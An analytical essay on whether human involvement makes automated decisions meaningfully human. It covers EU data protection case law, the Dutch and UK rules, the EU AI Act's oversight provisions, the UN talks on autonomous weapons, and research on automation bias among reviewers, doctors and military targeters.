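Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions can include rejecting a job application, refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. The regulation doesn't define "solely", and much of the European law on partly automated decisions concerns what that word means.

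Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so one fully automated step is not enough to trigger it. But if the word is read literally, a single human step anywhere in the process is enough to escape the rule. An employer could pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every rejection.

An organisation may lawfully automate a decision completely if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Human involvement can therefore take a process outside Article 22 if it comes before the decision, or serve as a remedy for the person affected after an automated decision.

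### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case on partly automated decisions is about a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the results to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

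SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, since a bank employee saw the score and could have granted the loan anyway, so the decision was not solely automated. The score was automated, but SCHUFA said it was only preparation for a decision. On this argument, Article 22 applies to neither step.

The Court rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The score therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether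 to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court was also worried about a gap in legal protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have used that right against SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated. The bank generally would not know. In a later case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held in 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

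SCHUFA partly answers Mireille Hildebrandt's concern that Article 22 applies only to the final decision, because an earlier step can now count as the decision if it largely settles the outcome. But the Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and it did not say whether it matters why the lender follows the score. Two banks could have the same refusal rate, one because its staff follow low scores without thinking, and the other because its staff check each low score against the applicant's records and find that it is right.

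The finding about low scores also shows why it matters whose outcomes are counted. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants. Thirty have low scores, and the staff refuse 29 of them. The other 70 have good scores, and the staff refuse 35 of them for reasons of their own. By Douer and Meyer's formula, the staff's share in the outcomes across all applicants is about 81 per cent. That overall figure hides the fact that an applicant with a low score has only a one in 30 chance of a loan, and these are the applicants who need the protection of Article 22.

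### Token involvement and the Dutch criteria

SCHUFA involved two organisations, but in the benefits office one ministry both runs the software and employs the official. The more obvious question there is whether the official's approval counts as human involvement at all. The EU's data protection authorities answered this in guidelines that predate the ruling. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

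In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, published a consultation draft that tries to turn this into practical criteria. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) sorts them into four groups:

- Human: the reviewer can consider all relevant factors, including some that the algorithm ignores, and can use their own discretion.
- Technology and design: the organisation considers how the interface, the amount and order of the data, and routine affect the reviewer, who may trust the algorithm too much or too little.
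- Process: the organisation attends to the timing of the review, the workload, and the reviewer's authority and support.
- Governance: the organisation trains reviewers, and tests and monitors how the arrangement works.

The examples show what a reviewer is supposed to add. An algorithm might flag a sum as suspiciously large because of a misplaced comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is confidential for their protection. It might rate a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. A person who can look beyond the algorithm's data would notice these mistakes quickly. The AP warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide which factors are relevant.

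The benefits official's approval probably fails that standard, because the official sees only the machine's summary. Giving the official a "refuse" button doesn't help. Access to the wage reports would help, as would permission to telephone the claimant, although the AP points out that a request for more information can itself burden people.

Two other examples concern pressure rather than missing information. In one, an experienced interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate's letter a nine. The interviewer may give way because a number is easier to defend than an impression. In the other, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells the software's designers and the human assessors not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. Even with every file they need, the assessors may not be free to judge the claims on their merits.

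The AP does not assume that people always improve decisions, because reviewers have biases of their own and may be worse than an algorithm at weighing many factors at once. The AP calls its criteria an aid rather than a checklist, and warns that focusing on the review process can distract from a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical no matter who makes it.

The Dutch draft's criteria are mainly about what reviewers are able to do, whereas the Court in SCHUFA looked at how far the outcome depended on the score. A conscientious reviewer with the full file who agrees with a very accurate tool 99 times out of 100 would do well on the Dutch criteria, but might still be "drawing strongly" on the tool. A reviewer who overruled the tool at random would fail the Dutch criteria badly, even though they would not be drawing strongly on it. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article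 22 would be wise to satisfy both tests.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act puts into statute a condition that European regulators had placed in guidelines.

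The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. This makes the steps before the human one relevant. If a bank's employee refuses a loan purely because of a credit score, the profiling counts against the claim that the employee's involvement was meaningful. But the wording still refers to the taking of "the decision", and it doesn't settle whether a score can itself be a decision. British courts may consider SCHUFA, but it does not bind them.

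Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. That would let them respond to new technology without a new Act, but also let a government that wanted more automation accept weaker review.

The test matters less than before because the Act also relaxes the underlying rule. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the benefits office, the woman whose wages the software counted twice would have these rights if the official's approval was not meaningful, but they might not help her in time because she could use them only after the payment had stopped.

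### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, approaches the problem from the design of the system. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim, in the words that the AP quotes, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and they must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate, to:

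- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under another provision of the Act, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

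Apart from that rule, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they make the decision. Someone who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. The article applies whether or not a process is solely automated, so it would still cover the benefits software if an official had to approve each decision.

A separate provision exempts some mixed pipelines from the Act's high-risk rules. The Act lists high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A system used for one of these purposes is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. Software that sorts incoming forms by type could qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Without this limit,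 the maker of a fraud filter could have argued, much as SCHUFA did, that the filter only prepared for a human decision.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

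### Whether one human function takes a weapon outside the rules

In the Geneva weapons talks, the question of how to treat decisions that are partly automated arises in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works from a draft that its chair revises after each round. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening during these tasks.

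The description joins the three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging targets) with "and", so read literally it excludes any weapon that needs a person for one of them. In Article 36's example, the person at the fire button performs the engagement, so the system would fall outside the description even though the machine identifies and selects every target.

Two features of the draft narrow this way out. Because it describes what a system *can* do, a weapon that is able to work alone is covered even if its users have switched on a mode that requires approval. The draft also says that a weapon does not escape merely because a human sets the parameters of the target. The results for some simple arrangements would probably be as follows:

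| Arrangement | What the person does | Within the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds and picks a vehicle, and cannot fire until a soldier presses a button | Engages | Probably not |
| The same software, with a setting that removes the need for the button | Engages, unless someone changes the setting | Yes |
| A soldier picks one tank on a screen, and a missile steers itself to that tank | Identifies and selects | No |
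| A soldier orders an attack on every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and drones look for them | Sets parameters | Yes |

The number of functions a definition lists also matters. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, quotes a Red Cross definition that lists only two, selecting and attacking, and treats identifying a target as part of selecting it. Suppose analysts identify ten tanks in satellite images, and a drone later chooses which of them to strike and when. Under the Geneva wording, the drone's makers could argue that people had performed one of the three functions. That argument is harder to make under the Red Cross definition, because the drone still does part of the selecting and all of the attacking. How much this matters depends on how long the drone waits to strike. If it strikes within minutes, the analysts have in effect chosen the targets, but after a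 week the tanks may be wrecks that civilians are stripping for parts.

Negotiators had considered wording on token human involvement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* records Panama's complaint that references to "nominal human input" had disappeared from a draft although most participants supported them. Such wording could have let states specify that a weapon remains autonomous when the human contribution is only nominal. The December draft has no equivalent to data protection law's rule on token involvement.

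A weapon outside the description is still subject to the law of war, but the draft's requirements, including those on human judgement and control, cover only the weapons within it. They set no standard for how well a person must understand a target before approving it. The omission affects systems that armed forces already use. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) mentions a report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. This averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people may have been checking them in parallel. If a person approved each strike, the Geneva description would not cover the system, whatever the quality of the checks.

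### From the December draft to the September report

The December draft did have a good deal to say about control of the weapons it covered. Under it, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that their use and effects complied with international law, particularly the law of war. It listed measures that states should take:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
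- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- A bar on significant changes to the mission by the system itself, including through learning during use.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
- Use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

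Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that earlier in 2025 the chair asked whether people need to exercise control when the weapon selects and engages a target, or can do so beforehand. Most of these measures can be taken beforehand, and none requires a person to approve a particular strike. Under the December draft, then, a weapon can still be autonomous when people set its limits in advance, but setting them can help keep the weapon under human control.

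The duty had also become weaker. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, from dig.watch, describes an earlier draft that prohibited using these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December, such judgement and control were "needed", and states "should" ensure them.

The chair's draft of July 2026 kept the core of this in its paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep the paragraph and to add the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". The July draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, none of which the December draft had mentioned, but it dropped the restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted that restriction restored, but only for objects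 that are military by nature. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries that agreed to it at nearly 130. According to a *Washington Post* investigation that IANS summarises, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, behind closed doors. The main changes were these:

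| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Regard for ethics | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Design and development of the weapons | Covered | Covered | Removed |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Not mentioned | Required | Removed |
| Traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required | Removed |

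The text therefore kept the general requirement of human control and judgement but lost much of the detail about what that requirement means. Explainability and traceability would have helped a commander understand why a weapon chose a target, and helped an investigator find out who was responsible. Without references to design and development, the text also covers less of the role of developers, whose choices Trabucco counts as part of human control. The losses are smaller when compared with the December version instead of the July one, because predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were all added between the two.

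The two delegations also deleted the provision that came closest to requiring case-by-case judgement, under which humans would have had to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The provision fit poorly with the definition, since a weapon that cannot strike until a person has reviewed the target arguably doesn't act without human intervention. But it would have given states a basis for asking how good that review was, which the definition alone does not.

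The definition also changed from earlier drafts, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It used to cover a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, and now covers one "operating together". The chair said that the two phrases mean the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, with the roles changing between attacks. Equipment that merely could contribute to an attack might now count as part of an autonomous weapon.

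The report refers to a system that acts "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This wording could make it harder or easier for a state to argue that a system is not autonomous because a person performs a single function. If an analyst at a distant headquarters confirms what a sensor has found, a state could say that this person intervened in the network, so the whole combination is not autonomous. Another state could reply that the analyst does not operate the weapon. The December wording at least tied the intervention to carrying out the three tasks.

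The report's definition also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In December, the group had specified that a weapon remained covered even if someone could use it without killing, for example to destroy objects. The new words may exclude systems that can only damage equipment. A drone that attacks radars would probably still be covered, because it could kill their crews.

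### The mandate of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty disagreed with the cuts but did not abandon the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress states had made. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had already backed the group's work as a basis for negotiating. The decision on negotiations fell to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva in November.

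Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, however, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of these terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

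The group of experts now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. US domestic policy is also unsettled. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and IANS reports that the new version had not appeared by late September.

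Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The wording gives this view some support. The group's new mandate is for the instrument itself and has an end date, whereas its previous mandate, from 2023, was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument.

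Critics argue that the change commits nobody to anything. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result an "empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years. Stop Killer Robots warned that armed forces are already using the technology while states delay. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states wanting such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

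The critics are right about the legal position, because either Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028. A state that wants the protocol to restore human review of AI-selected targets, or to stop a nominal approval from taking a weapon outside the rules, will also need both countries to agree.

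## What people placed inside automated processes change

European data protection law, the EU AI Act and the Geneva drafts all give weight to a person who can overrule a machine. That person protects claimants, patients or civilians only by noticing when the machine is wrong and making a better decision. Several researchers argue that people usually can't do this reliably, and that giving them the role can make matters worse.

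### The sceptics' case

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that little evidence supports these policies, because most research suggests that people can't do the checking the policies call for.

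The best-known obstacle is automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. People also err by rejecting the machine's advice. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically to detain someone whose score favored release. Explanations of the machine's reasoning, which many policies recommend, can make people trust a wrong answer more.

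Green also draws on an irony the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects the idea that a weapon with AI is a neutral tool. She argues that the operator is one element in a network of sensors, software and screens that shapes what the operator notices and what seems reasonable to do. The US Army's ATLAS programme, for example, aims to help tank crews find and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest". A crew member still decides, but from a list and at a pace that others have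 designed. Green cites experiments that support part of Schwarz's claim. In simulated court decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to everything else.

Bode and Watts (2021) surveyed 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that human control over particular targeting decisions has become "meaningless" in two senses. The systems are too fast and complex for their operators to deliberate, and armed forces have come to expect less of operators after decades of delegating a little more to machines. Operators who once controlled the system now mostly supervise it, in roles that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex".

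If the sceptics are right, simply having a human reviewer can do harm. Officials and the public may accept a poor system because they believe someone is checking it, and that person may take the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they were also blamed for the failure of software they had not chosen, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

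### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between fully automated decisions and decisions in which people took part. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system to identify fraud and set penalties. The system decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had involved an investigator. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent, but that figure comes from an earlier, incomplete review.

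The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, which is evidence that human involvement can make a difference. But the agency hadn't assigned cases to investigators at random, so those cases may have been easier to get right. The investigators' involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the improvement may have come from asking claimants for their side rather than from the investigators' skill at judging the computer's output.

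A reversal rate of 44 per cent is still terrible. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), partly explains it. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff. In 72 per cent of them, it had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $7,800, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks, so she seems to have worked the whole time and hidden it.

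An investigator who accepted the averaging could have caught the computer's other errors but would still have confirmed the finding of fraud, however carefully they read the file. To find the mistake in the averaging, they needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, and the agency says employers often failed to provide one.

The agency's final report stresses another reason for the reversals, which is that in most of them the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. A computer can't determine intent from a wage record, whereas a person can at least ask the claimant. But the agency also made poor decisions when people were involved. In the year to September 2016, after it had stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, administrative law judges reversed or changed its decisions in 41 per cent of appeals. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this figure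 overstates the agency's usual error rate, but it doesn't suggest that people decided well either.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Michigan's computer was wrong so often that even a mediocre investigator could help. Review is harder to justify when the machine is usually right. Suppose an office makes 10,000 automated decisions, and its reviewers catch half of the machine's errors but also wrongly reverse 1 per cent of its correct decisions:

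| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, yet they nearly halve the errors of a bad machine and add half as many again to those of a good one. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and f the share of its correct decisions that they spoil, review reduces the number of errors only if

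e × c > (1 − e) × f

The formula counts all errors as equally bad. If wrongly stopping a payment does ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, an office might accept many mistaken reversals in the claimant's favour to prevent a few wrongly stopped payments.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

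The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
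| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for overruling the AI. This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks at which the AI outperforms their staff.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers covered only generative systems and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts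 of a task, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

The 2026 analysis was itself largely automated. AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and they acknowledge that an early error could affect everything after it. The agreement with the 2024 analysis, which people carried out, makes it less likely that such errors produced the main result.

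*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three trials with doctors that fit the same pattern. In the first, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, from 2025 and 2026, doctors performed better with a language model than without one but did not clearly outperform the model alone.

Control is different from average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a rare disaster, and most experiments would miss this because they count every mistake equally. An organisation may also want a person involved so that somebody is accountable for the outcome. But an organisation that justifies the reviewer by accuracy has to show that the reviewer and machine together are more accurate than the machine alone, not just more accurate than the reviewer alone.

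### What happens when the machine is wrong

Averages also don't show how people perform when the advice is bad. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

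Experience therefore helped, but not nearly enough. The experiment probably overstates the problem in ordinary practice, because the AI was fictitious and the researchers made almost a third of its later suggestions wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a real product that was wrong so often, but a radiologist who had seen only good suggestions would have no warning when the bad ones began.

Language models create the same risk in a different form, because they can give reasons and cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected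 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

The sources strongly affected which advice the doctors resisted. In 48 cases, a doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. These numbers are small, but the doctors were doing what advocates of oversight ask for, forming their own view before examining the evidence. However, the model had selected that evidence, so checking its sources was not an independent check on its answer.

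Chanda and colleagues deny that this was automation bias in the sense of blind deference, since the doctors resisted wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time overall. Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors with AI training could consult or ignore a language model, which gave some of them erroneous recommendations and others error-free ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those exposed to errors scored an estimated 14 points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of bad advice rather than the effect of using AI at all.

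Other studies found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The figure is low partly because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. The experts changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times, and more than half of those changes were for the worse. Time pressure didn't make the experts switch to a wrong answer more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

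A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is better evidence that experts can resist an AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and in only 12 of those did a pathologist make a diagnosis worse by adopting its error. That is one in ten of the AI's mistakes, far below the rate for mammograms. How strongly automation bias affects experts therefore varies with the task, the quality of the advice and what else the expert can see.

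### Influence without obedience

A reviewer can often disagree with a machine and still be influenced by it. The European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done sums or how much money that applicant had paid back.

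Some professionals chose alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory AI as the fair one. They tended to favour women when they worked without AI. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

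Yet the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant in only about 55 per cent of cases. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

The two findings are compatible, because a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices can change who gets the jobs. An auditor who looked only at how often people overruled the AI would have judged them independent and missed the discrimination. Some policies nevertheless treat frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful review. Green objects that if officials have to overrule an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

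The experiment used small payments and invented hiring decisions, so its exact effects may not carry over to a real office. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A real employer could therefore make the problem better or worse, depending on what it rewards. In its summary of the results, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab concluded that individual oversight was insufficient. It recommended clearer rules on when to override and regular monitoring of outcomes.

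### Twenty seconds per case

Some reviewers have only seconds for each case. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a day and allows 20 seconds for each. The review takes almost 56 hours, or about seven eight-hour shifts without a break. Each reviewer gets 1,440 cases, and if 1 per cent of the machine's decisions are wrong, about 14 errors are scattered among them. The office can truthfully say that a person reviews every case, but it would need about 208 reviewers instead of seven to spend ten minutes on each.

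In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

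The testimony is anonymous and concerns the early part of the war, so it doesn't establish how long reviews usually took. If it is accurate, more time alone would not have fixed the reviews, because confirming that a target is male can reveal that the software has mistakenly marked a woman, but not that it has marked the wrong man.

The pace of targeting was higher still when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck 13,000 targets in the first month with the help of Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

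These figures show how widely the military used the software, but not how well people checked its output. If 50 people were reviewing targets at any one time on the first day, each of the roughly 1,000 targets could have received 72 minutes of attention. The review might have been longer if most targets came from plans made months earlier, or might have taken seconds if a few officers approved long lists. Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may outpace human checks, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but the number of strikes alone can't confirm it.

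A deadly strike on a school in Minab raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Maven supported nearly every strike, but that doesn't tell us whether software, an outdated record or a person's misjudgement put the school on a target list. We also can't assume that AI made targeting more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm had increased during early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that AI caused the harm, but it counts against claims that the technology was already protecting civilians.

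A faster reviewer might not help in air defence. Bode and Watts study several cases in which air defence systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. This fits the sceptics' account that operators have too little time and information to question a machine.

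The case of Iran Air flight 655 fits it less well. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Under stress, they misread or disregarded the data rather than deferring to it, and more trust in the display might have saved the passengers.

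Bode and Watts chose these cases because they involved failures, so the cases can't show how often operators prevent a mistaken attack. They do show that adding a person to a fast system adds a safeguard but also another possible source of error.

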